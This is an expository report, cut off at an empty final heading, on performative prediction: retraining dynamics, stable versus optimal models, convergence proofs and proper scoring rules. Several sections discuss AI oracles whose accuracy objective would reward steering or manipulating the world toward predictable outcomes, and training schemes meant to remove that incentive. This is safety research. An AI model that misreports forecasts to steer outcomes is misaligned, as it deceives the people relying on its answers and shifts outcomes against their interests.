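# Performatively stable and performatively optimal predictors under repeated retraining

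## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A performative prediction changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. This can happen wherever people act on a forecast. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a video puts it at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and so helps the prediction come true. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, since drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it. Economists have argued about such effects for about a century. Machine-learning researchers took them up much later. The effects matter to them because companies routinely fit new models to data that their older models helped to produce.

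The subject also bears on oracles, a proposal in AI safety for AI systems that only answer questions. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. Although the oracle makes no trades, people buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the direction it predicted.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce a valid economic forecast, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that altered the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both numbers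 between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph crosses the unit square from the left edge to the right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ. A forecast at that meeting point, called a fixed point or self-consistent forecast, is still correct after its publication.

### Models, data and retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper of the machine-learning work, begins with a simplified example of a bank whose model estimates that a loan applicant has an elevated risk of default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. The estimate may have been accurate for people who borrowed at ordinary rates, but it is too low for people who borrow at the high rate it led the bank to charge.

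To describe such cases, Perdomo and colleagues change one assumption of supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from past examples to predict an outcome Y from features X. The examples ordinarily come from one fixed distribution, but here the distribution depends on the model. The model's parameters, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map, D, takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For the bank, D(θ) describes applicants and their repayments when the bank sets its rates using model θ, and a model that scores some group more harshly yields a D(θ) with more defaults in that group. D(θ) depends only on the currently deployed model, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The map's sensitivity, ε,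 is an upper bound on how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much probability must be shifted, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. At ε = 0 the model has no effect on the data, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a single example z = (x, y). The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

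PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A bank that wanted to minimize this quantity directly would need to know how borrowers respond to models it has never used, and it generally does not. What organizations do in practice is retrain. The bank deploys a model, collects repayment records, fits a new model to them, deploys that one, and carries on. In the exact form of the procedure, repeated risk minimization, each round picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data from the round before:

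θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes this loop between model and data as unavoidable in real-world learning systems. Actual lending is more complicated than the formula because a bank sees repayments only from the applicants it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that ordinary retraining can fail to converge when outcomes are missing in this way. The discussion below assumes that the bank sees every applicant's outcome.

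### Performative stability and performative optimality

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. In symbols, θ_PS is stable if

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The distribution on the right stays fixed at D(θ_PS) while the search runs over all θ. Retraining on those data returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. The bank can check whether its model is stable by collecting current records, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Another model may still have lower loss once deployed.

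A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with its effect on the data counted in:

θ_PO = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The only change is inside the brackets after D, but it means that each candidate model is now evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. Current records are therefore not enough to confirm that a model is optimal, because they don't include the data that deploying other models would have produced.

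Performative risk depends on a model's parameters through both the loss and the data distribution, so a new model can lower it in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these by writing φ for the model now in use and splitting the risk of a new model θ into the sum of its loss on the current data D(φ) and the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. A bank is learning when it finds a better predictor of default among its present customers, and steering when it adopts a model because that model will make its customers easier to predict.

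Probability forecasts are usually judged by a proper scoring rule, which a forecaster maximizes in expectation by reporting the probabilities it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, this guarantee assumes that the report cannot affect the outcome. For reports that can, they write f(p) for the forecaster's belief about the outcome given that it has reported p. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning f(p) = p, because readers can base decisions on a forecast only if it is close to what will happen after it is announced. Under a strictly proper score, the performatively stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, since the best report when outcomes follow f(p) is f(p) itself.

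### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between performative stability and performative optimality with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X takes the value 1 or −1. The outcome Y is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX and 0 otherwise, where μ is the link between feature and outcome that exists regardless of the model, and ε is the strength of the model's own effect. The model forecasts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The coin can serve as a crude version of the bank, with X = 1 for applicants from a riskier group and Y = 1 for default. A larger θ then means a higher forecast of default for that group, a higher interest rate, and more defaults.

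The numbers below come from the paper's formulas with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, values chosen for this report; the original example keeps both as symbols. Suppose the bank starts with θ = 0, a model that forecasts 0.5 for everybody. For X = 1 the outcome then has probability ½ + 0.2 = 0.70, the same as when forecasts have no effect (ε = 0). The best fit to these data is θ = 0.2, which forecasts 0.70. But once the bank deploys that model, the forecast adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the probability, raising it to 0.74, so the forecast of 0.70 is now too low. The bank then retrains, and each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on.

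| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Probability after deployment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.2500 |
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
| Round 2 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| Round 3 | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, the only stable point. Each round of retraining cuts the remaining distance to a fifth, so 0.25 is an attracting fixed point. If retraining moves away from a fixed point, the point is repelling, but it still meets the definition of stability. Convergence depends on the model's influence being weak, in a sense that Perdomo and colleagues make precise.

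Performative risk in this example is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is minimized at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. The optimal model forecasts 0.833 for an event that then happens with probability 0.767. Overstating the forecast lowers the risk because an event with probability p has an irreducible squared loss of p(1 − p), which shrinks as p moves away from one half. The overstatement raises the event's probability from 0.75 to 0.767, which reduces the irreducible loss from 0.1875 to 0.1789. It also adds a squared error of 0.0044, about half of that reduction.

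Retraining would never reveal this. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875, and it does better only after its deployment has shifted the data in its favour. If the bank deployed θ = 0.333, the next two rounds of retraining would return 0.267 and then 0.253, moving back towards the stable point. Stable and optimal models coincide in this example only when ε = 0, and they differ far beyond this example.

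The stable model has two attractive properties. It is honest in the sense of Oesterheld and colleagues, since it forecasts 0.75 for an event of probability 0.75. And no training step rewarded a model for moving the outcome, because each candidate was scored on data that the previous model had already fixed. Still, the outcome moved from 0.70 to 0.75. Of every hundred borrowers in the riskier group, five default who would not have defaulted if the bank had kept its initial uninformative model. In the safer group the default rate falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so if the groups are equal in size, the overall rate does not change, and an observer who looked only at that rate would miss both shifts. The optimal model moves the riskier group's default rate from 0.70 to 0.767, so in this case three quarters of the shift occurs without any reward for shifting.

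### Control incentive and influence

The stable model lacks what *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines as a control incentive. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from a decision to the things it affects and on to a utility, the quantity that the decision-maker maximizes. A control incentive on a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. In the paper's example, a lecturer who cares about test results must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness among the students also affects results, but the lecturer's decision doesn't affect who falls ill, so the lecturer has no control incentive on illness.

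*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the same analysis to an algorithm that chooses posts for a user to maximize clicks. Because posts shape the user's opinions, and opinions shape clicks, the algorithm can get more clicks by showing polarizing material that makes the user click more predictably. Its designers wanted only posts that suit the user's existing interests.

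An oracle has a control incentive when changing the world through its outputs can improve its training objective. It has influence whenever its outputs affect the world, whether or not anything rewards that effect. A model that minimizes performative risk has both, since its forecast changes the outcome and the outcome enters its loss. In repeated retraining, the forecast still changes the outcome, but the model is selected without accounting for how each candidate would change later outcomes.

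In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish removing an incentive for some behaviour from prohibiting the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. They think removing the incentive is often better, because people's preferences also change for good reasons, such as sound arguments, and nobody should want a system that works to keep those preferences fixed. They also point out that influencing the data is not bad in itself. For example, if a device that warns drivers of imminent collisions works well, the collisions it predicts do not happen.

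The safety case for oracles relies on the incentive half of this distinction. Rubi and Johannes worry that an oracle scored on accuracy that takes its own effects into account would gain from making the world more predictable, and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a malign superintelligence. They would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to get something close to this through consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards, ranks or selects a model for the downstream effects of its deployed answers. The model may still forecast those effects. They argue that performativity requires care in turning the model's estimates into published answers, but does not by itself give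 the model a reason to pursue hidden goals. *AI Safety* (2026), written for general readers, makes the stronger claim that the design removes the incentives for the model to manipulate people, conceal information or acquire influence in order to bring about a preferred outcome.

Even if all of that is granted, the five extra defaults remain. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines a stable model as one that "actively shapes data" so that its own predictions look optimal in hindsight, so a stable model can still change the world it predicts. This raises the question of whether it is enough for an AI that only answers questions to have no control incentive when its answers still influence the world.

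Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks influence is the wrong target, because people consult an oracle to be informed, and hence moved, by its answers, and an answer that changed nothing would be useless to them. He worries that a question often has several self-consistent answers, and that a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule picks among them. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of how far apart such answers can be. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw. With the response function they choose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. A forecaster with nothing to gain from a run could publish 10% or 90% and be exactly right either way, and the definition of stability does not rank one above the other.

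## Proofs about where repeated retraining ends up

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of a single number between 0 and 1 exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem is the corresponding result for objects with many components, such as a model's parameters. By this theorem, any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex region into itself maps at least one point to itself. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

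Let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns when θ is the model in use. A stable model is a fixed point of G, so at least one exists if G is continuous and maps a closed, bounded, convex region into itself. Perdomo and colleagues prove existence without requiring G to be continuous. They assume that the parameter region is closed, bounded and convex, that the data distribution has finite sensitivity, and that the loss is continuous, and convex in the parameters.

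Knowing that a fixed point exists does not help a forecaster who cannot find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers left open how to find one. A forecaster can search for the fixed point by retraining, without knowing in advance how people will react, and the main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model.

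### The convergence theorem

The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Strong convexity (γ).** As a function of the parameters, the loss on any example curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. Such a function has only one lowest point, and its slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from that point.
- **Smoothness (β).** The gradient of the loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or in the example.
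- **Sensitivity (ε).** W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′, where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance.

Under these assumptions, one round of retraining satisfies

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Convergence is linear, meaning that each round removes at least a fixed proportion of the remaining distance. Getting within a distance δ of the stable model takes at most about log(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds. By this formula, 14 rounds are enough to reduce the starting distance a thousandfold when ρ = 0.5, 70 when ρ = 0.9, and 691 when ρ = 0.99.

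In the biased-coin example, β and γ both equal 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2 and each round cut the remaining distance to a fifth. For a loss with β = 1 and γ = 0.01, the condition is stricter and requires a sensitivity below 0.01. Because the theorem guarantees a unique stable point, a case like the bank run, with three self-consistent forecasts, can arise only where people react too strongly for the theorem to apply.

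### The contraction proof

The proof compares two rounds of retraining that start from different deployed models, θ and θ′, and shows that the resulting models are closer together than θ and θ′ are. Let a = G(θ) be the best model for the data D(θ), let b = G(θ′) be the best model for D(θ′), and let r be the distance between a and b. Every slope in the following steps is taken at b, in the direction pointing directly away from a.

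1. On the data D(θ), the expected loss has its minimum at a. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ per unit of distance, so at b, a distance r away, the slope is at least γr.
2. On the data D(θ′), the expected loss has its minimum at b. The slope there cannot be positive, because a small step back towards a would then lower the loss.
3. The two slopes therefore differ by at least γr. Both are averages of the same quantity, the slope of the loss on a single example, taken over two different distributions. By smoothness, this quantity changes by at most β when the example moves by one unit. The distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, so the two averages differ by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
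4. It follows that γr ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives the inequality in the theorem.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a function that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the function repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. Because retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, setting θ′ to that model shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

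Intuitively, sensitivity limits how far the data move when the model changes, and strong convexity limits how far the best model moves when the data change. Retraining converges if the product of the two effects is less than one.

### Why convexity is not enough

A loss that is convex but not strongly convex has γ = 0. Step 1 then puts no limit on r, because a tiny change in the data can move the lowest point of a nearly flat loss from one end of the range to the other.

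Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ, and an outcome y that equals ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive, and the best model for those data is θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, and the best model is then θ = 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The only stable model is θ = 0, a repelling fixed point that retraining reaches only if it starts there.

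Adding a quadratic term (γ/2)θ² to this loss makes it strongly convex. The best model for the data that θ produces becomes −ρθ, cut off at −1 and 1, so each round reverses the sign and multiplies the size by ρ:

| ρ | Successive models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8, −0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | converges to 0 |
| 1 | 0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8 | alternates |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.8, 1, −1 | moves away, then alternates |

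Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β, so the condition ε < γ/β cannot be loosened. They also prove that retraining can fail if the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity.

One remedy suggested by the table is to add a large enough quadratic penalty to any convex loss to bring ρ below 1. But a heavy penalty pulls every model towards the same simple predictor. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that such a penalty can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

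### Neural networks, gradient steps and finite data

The theorem does not cover large neural networks. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, gives different parameters but identical predictions. A network's loss therefore generally has several equally low points, whereas a strongly convex function has only one lowest point. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, show that only the expected loss needs to be strongly convex, not the loss on each example. This extends the result to ordinary linear regression with sufficiently varied features, but not to neural networks. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a 2023 analysis by Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, aimed at neural networks, that uses a different continuity condition on how the data respond to the model.

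For nonconvex losses, Anagnostides and colleagues use a weaker, local version of performative stability, defined by a first-order condition. On the data that a model produces, the loss must not slope appreciably downhill in any permitted direction. Further gradient steps on that data would hardly change such a model, but retraining from scratch on the same data could still find a better one.

The theorem also assumes that the bank finds the exact best model in every round. Perdomo and colleagues relax this with repeated gradient descent, in which the bank takes one step of size η down the slope of the loss on current data and then redeploys. With η at most 2/(β + γ), this converges to the unique stable model if

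ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

When β = γ, the right-hand side is below one half, compared with 1 for exact retraining. Lee and Zrnic later recovered the full range ε < γ/β with a suitable step size, so the stricter condition came from the earlier proof. Both proofs require strong convexity.

A real bank also has only a limited number of records from each round. If ε < γ/(2β) and each round supplies enough records, the retrained model comes within a distance δ of the stable model with high probability and stays there, though sampling noise prevents it from getting steadily closer. But the number of records the 2020 proof requires per round grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. With εδ = 0.1 and ten dimensions, this is about ten billion records per round, ignoring constant factors.

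### Cycles and strong reactions

Finite sensitivity rules out reactions that jump, but reactions do jump when people act on a cutoff. For example, a school may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed value, or a doctor may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a fixed value.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model forecasts a single number θ between 0 and 1 under squared loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is 1, the best model is θ = 1, which makes the next outcome 0. The best model is then θ = 0, which makes the outcome 1 again. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. The performatively optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of 0.25, while both models in the cycle have a loss of 1, the largest possible. Squared loss is strongly convex and smooth in this example,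 so the outcome's jump at θ = ½ alone causes the failure. This is the self-defeating forecast that worried Morgenstern, and the 1954 argument doesn't apply because the outcome is a discontinuous function of the forecast.

Retraining can also fail when reactions are continuous. If ρ is above 1, a stable model still exists under the conditions given earlier, but retraining may cycle around it. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable model by any method, even approximately, is PPAD-hard once ρ exceeds 1 by a small margin that depends on the desired precision. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

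The construction uses a quadratic loss, ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, where z = g(θ) is the outcome that the model itself causes. The best model for an outcome z is z itself, so retraining applies g repeatedly, and the stable models are the fixed points of g. Given a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, the construction sets g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ small. The functions g and T have the same fixed points, but g barely moves its input, and its sensitivity is only slightly above 1. A method that quickly found stable models at that sensitivity would also quickly find the fixed points of T. The precision has to be finer by the same factor λ, which is why the margin above 1 and the precision are linked.

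The difficulty remains even when g is affine (a linear function plus a constant). This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that any particular lender's model will fail to settle. But the hard cases use one of the simplest losses in machine learning, and a general method for large neural networks would presumably have to handle them too.

### Randomizing between models

Work since 2025 avoids both obstacles by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Perdomo (2025) studies the case where predictions affect outcomes but not features. For example, a forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but not their past smoking.

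His method comes from online forecasting, where an algorithm issues forecasts one at a time and must do well even against an adversary who picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. A population that reacts to forecasts is a special, usually milder, case of such an adversary, so the guarantees hold for any reaction, continuous or not, as long as the outcomes are bounded.

One suitable algorithm, K29, sums its past errors y − p, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. The weights also depend on the candidate forecast p, and the algorithm looks for a p that makes the sum zero. It forecasts 1 if the sum is still zero or positive at p = 1, and 0 if the sum is zero or negative at p = 0. Whatever the outcome, the new error cannot push the accumulated errors further in the direction they already lean, so they grow slowly. The finished predictor keeps all n past versions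 of the algorithm and picks one at random for each new case.

Perdomo requires the average of c(x, p)(y − p) to be close to zero for each test function c(x, p) in a list. If the only test function is the constant 1, the average forecast has to equal the average outcome, which is the guarantee considered in the 1954 papers. With longer lists, the two have to match within groups of people and at each level of forecast, a property called multicalibration. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in ordinary estimation.

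A small example shows why randomizing helps. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 after a higher one. No single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.50 and 0.52, the event has probability 0.51 either way, which equals the average forecast.

For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster that passes suitable tests built from a set of rival models is performatively stable relative to those rivals, meaning that none of them has a lower loss on the data that the forecaster produces. Its performative risk may still be the highest possible. The rivals can be neural networks. With m tests and n cases, the error is roughly √(m/n), so a list of a thousand networks would need about ten million cases to bring the error down to 0.01. But the forecaster itself is a random mixture of K29's past versions,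 so the theorem does not apply to a network that a company retrains by gradient descent.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the approach to cases where predictions also change the features, and to many more losses. An online algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round tends to zero. The theorem concerns a forecaster that each time picks at random one of the models θ₁, …, θ_T that a no-regret algorithm deploys over T rounds. For every distribution map D, this mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T, meaning that no single model would lower the average loss by more than Regret_T/T on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

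The proof compares the mixture with a fixed alternative and splits the difference in their losses into two parts. One is the average regret on the examples the algorithm received, which is small by assumption. The other is the gap between the losses on those examples and their expected values. This gap averages to zero because the algorithm chooses each model before it receives the resulting example.

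Ordinary retraining becomes a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses if each round uses all the data collected so far and not just the latest batch. In the threshold example, starting from θ = 0, the successive models are then

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

The forecasts approach ½, which in this example is also the performatively optimal forecast. This generalized stability is weaker than the original kind. The example has no stable model, so none of the models in the mixture is stable. In every round the outcome is either certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, and a forecast near ½ doesn't predict which.

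The bound on instability falls in proportion to (log T)/T for strongly convex losses, and to 1/√T for gradient descent on losses that are merely convex. The theorem requires an algorithm with a proven regret bound. It does not mention convexity, but every algorithm the paper supplies needs a convex loss. The theorem would apply to a large neural network only if someone proved a regret bound for the network's training.

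Mixtures of this kind take many deployments to build, and a large social media platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the paper that gives this figure, presents an algorithm for convex losses and any D. It finds a stable mixture in about d·log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ the tolerated instability, by repeatedly cutting the space of possible solutions in two. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, it needs about 140 deployments with 20 parameters and τ = 0.001, compared with about a million for gradient descent on a convex loss. For a network with a billion parameters, the same formula gives about seven billion deployments, so the method is unsuitable for large models even apart from the requirement of convexity.

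Farina and Perdomo also show that, under the three assumptions of the 2020 theorem and with ρ at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in their stable mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate for ever. The number of deployments their method needs stays bounded as ρ approaches 1, unlike the number of rounds plain retraining needs.

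### Outside changes, memory and several forecasters

Because D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, the original framework leaves out changes that come from outside and any memory in the population. Lee and Zrnic add the outside changes. In their partially performative setting, a share α of the data in each round comes from a distribution P that the model does not affect, and the rest comes from D(θ). Both α and P may change over time. The contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − α)ρ, so the condition for retraining to keep up with the stable model weakens to

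ε < γ / ((1 − α_min)β),

where α_min is the smallest share in any round. If at least half of the data always come from people whom the model does not influence, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity. The drawback is that the stable model now moves whenever P does, and retraining follows behind it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss over the moving stable models by a constant plus a multiple of the total distance that those models travel. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly and badly when they change fast. The proof still assumes a strongly convex expected loss, so it doesn't cover large networks either.

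Several forecasters may also shape the same data, as when competing navigation apps send drivers onto the same roads. Narang and colleagues earlier proved convergence in this case if the square root of the sum of the forecasters' squared ρ values is below 1. Four forecasters with ρ = 0.5 each fail that test, although each would converge alone. The no-regret theorem has no such condition. If every forecaster runs a no-regret algorithm, then choosing a past round at random and using everyone's models from that round is stable for each of them.

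The theorem also extends to populations with memory, such as listeners whose taste in music reflects years of recommendations. The data may then depend on the whole history of deployed models. The theorem guarantees that no fixed model would have had an appreciably lower average loss on the data that this sequence of models produced.

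## Proofs that accuracy-maximizing forecasts differ from stable ones

When retraining converges, it ends at a stable forecast, which is honest. But a forecaster that maximizes its score on realized outcomes would usually publish a different forecast. In the biased-coin example, the optimal model overstated the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, and they bound the size of the error.

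### Why predictable outcomes score better

Take an event that either happens or doesn't. Let p be the forecast, q the probability of the event, and G(p) the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the event really has probability p. Gneiting and Raftery showed in 2007 that every proper scoring rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where S(p, q) is the expected score, G is a convex function and G′ is its slope. The right-hand side is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the graph of G at p. Under a strictly proper rule this line lies below the graph everywhere except at p. So if q is fixed, the forecaster does best by reporting q itself.

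Under the usual scoring rules, an honest forecaster's expected score G is lowest when the event's probability q is one half and rises as q approaches 0 or 1. The quadratic score, which for two outcomes equals 1 minus twice the squared error, gives an honest forecaster 0.5 for a fair coin and 1 for a certain event. The logarithmic score, whose negative is the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, gives −0.69 and 0. These differences don't affect the best forecast if the forecast cannot change q. But if q is a function f(p) of the forecast p, the forecaster has an incentive to push the event towards certainty.

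A small increase in p then changes the expected score at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p),

where G″ is the curvature of G and f′ is the slope of the reaction, meaning how much the event's probability changes per unit of change in the forecast. The term containing f(p) − p rewards accuracy, and the term containing f′(p) rewards steering. At a fixed point f(p) equals p, so the accuracy term is zero, but the steering term usually isn't. A forecaster who moves slightly away from the honest report therefore loses almost nothing in accuracy and gains in proportion to the move.

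### Honest forecasts are rarely optimal

Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any p* that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is p* but under which some other report scores higher. The proof starts with f(p) = p, where every report is honest because the outcome probabilities match it. Some report p′ then scores higher than p*, because the expected score of an honest report, G(p), is strictly convex. The proof then changes the reaction to f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*, which pulls the outcome probabilities slightly towards p*. For any α above zero, p* is the only fixed point, but the score of p′ changes continuously with α, so p′ still scores higher than p* when α is small enough. For example, with the quadratic score, p* = 0.6 and α = 0.1, a forecast of 1 gives the event a probability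 of 0.96 and scores 0.92, compared with 0.52 for the honest forecast. Repeated retraining would still converge to 0.6, because the reaction function has a slope of 0.9, which is below 1.

The proposition does not establish how common such cases are. By Theorem 2, if the reaction function is drawn at random from a smooth, spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both honest and optimal. With two outcomes, this is because the rate above is zero at a fixed point only if the reaction function is flat there or if G′ is zero there, which for the quadratic score happens only at one half. The theorem excludes forecasts of complete certainty, which can be both honest and optimal. For example, if announcing a bank run makes the run certain, a forecast of 1 is exactly right and earns the highest possible score.

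Theorem 3 limits the error. For n outcomes, p is a list of n probabilities, and the optimal report satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

L_f is an upper bound on the strength of the reaction, g is the slope of G, and γ is the smallest curvature of G at p. A forecaster with little influence therefore cannot gain from a large misreport. With the quadratic score, the bound becomes L_f times the distance between the report and the forecast that gives every outcome the same probability.

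If L_f is below 1, Theorem 4 also implies that the distance between the optimal report p and the unique fixed point p* is at most the same bound divided by 1 − L_f. This distance is at most the error ‖p − f(p)‖ plus the distance from f(p) to p*, which is at most L_f times the distance from p to p*. The distance from p to p* is therefore at most ‖p − f(p)‖/(1 − L_f). No comparable bound holds when L_f is 1 or more.

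### A worked case

Suppose that the event has a fixed point at 0.6 and that the reaction has a slope of 0.3, so that f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6). These values serve as an illustration, and the results follow from the formulas above. For the quadratic score, setting the rate of change to zero gives

p − f(p) = 0.3(p − ½).

The optimal forecast exceeds the event's probability by the reaction slope times the forecast's distance from one half. That forecast is p = 0.675, and the event then has probability 0.6225.

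| Report | Probability after report | Score if honest at that probability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.6000 | 0.5200 | 0 | 0.5200 |
| 0.650 | 0.6150 | 0.5265 | 0.0025 | 0.5240 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.5300 | 0.0055 | 0.5245 |
| 0.750 | 0.6450 | 0.5421 | 0.0221 | 0.5200 |

A forecast of 0.75 is wrong by more than ten percentage points but scores as well as the honest forecast. The optimal report's error of 0.0525 exactly meets the bound of Theorem 3, since 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525. Its distance of 0.075 from the fixed point also meets the bound of Theorem 4. (Measuring lengths over both outcomes multiplies both sides of each inequality by √2.) The bound of Theorem 3 also gives the overstatement for the biased coin, where the slope was 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067.

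The direction of the misreport depends on how people react. If people worked against the forecast, with a slope of −0.3, the optimal report would be 0.581 and the event would have probability 0.606. The forecaster would understate the probability to make the event slightly more likely. If the slope is above one half, the expected score has no peak between 0 and 1, so the optimal report is either 0 or 1. With a slope of 0.6 and the same fixed point, the optimal report would be 1, and the event would then have probability 0.84. Retraining would still converge to 0.6, where the forecast matches the event's probability.

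### What a different scoring rule can repair

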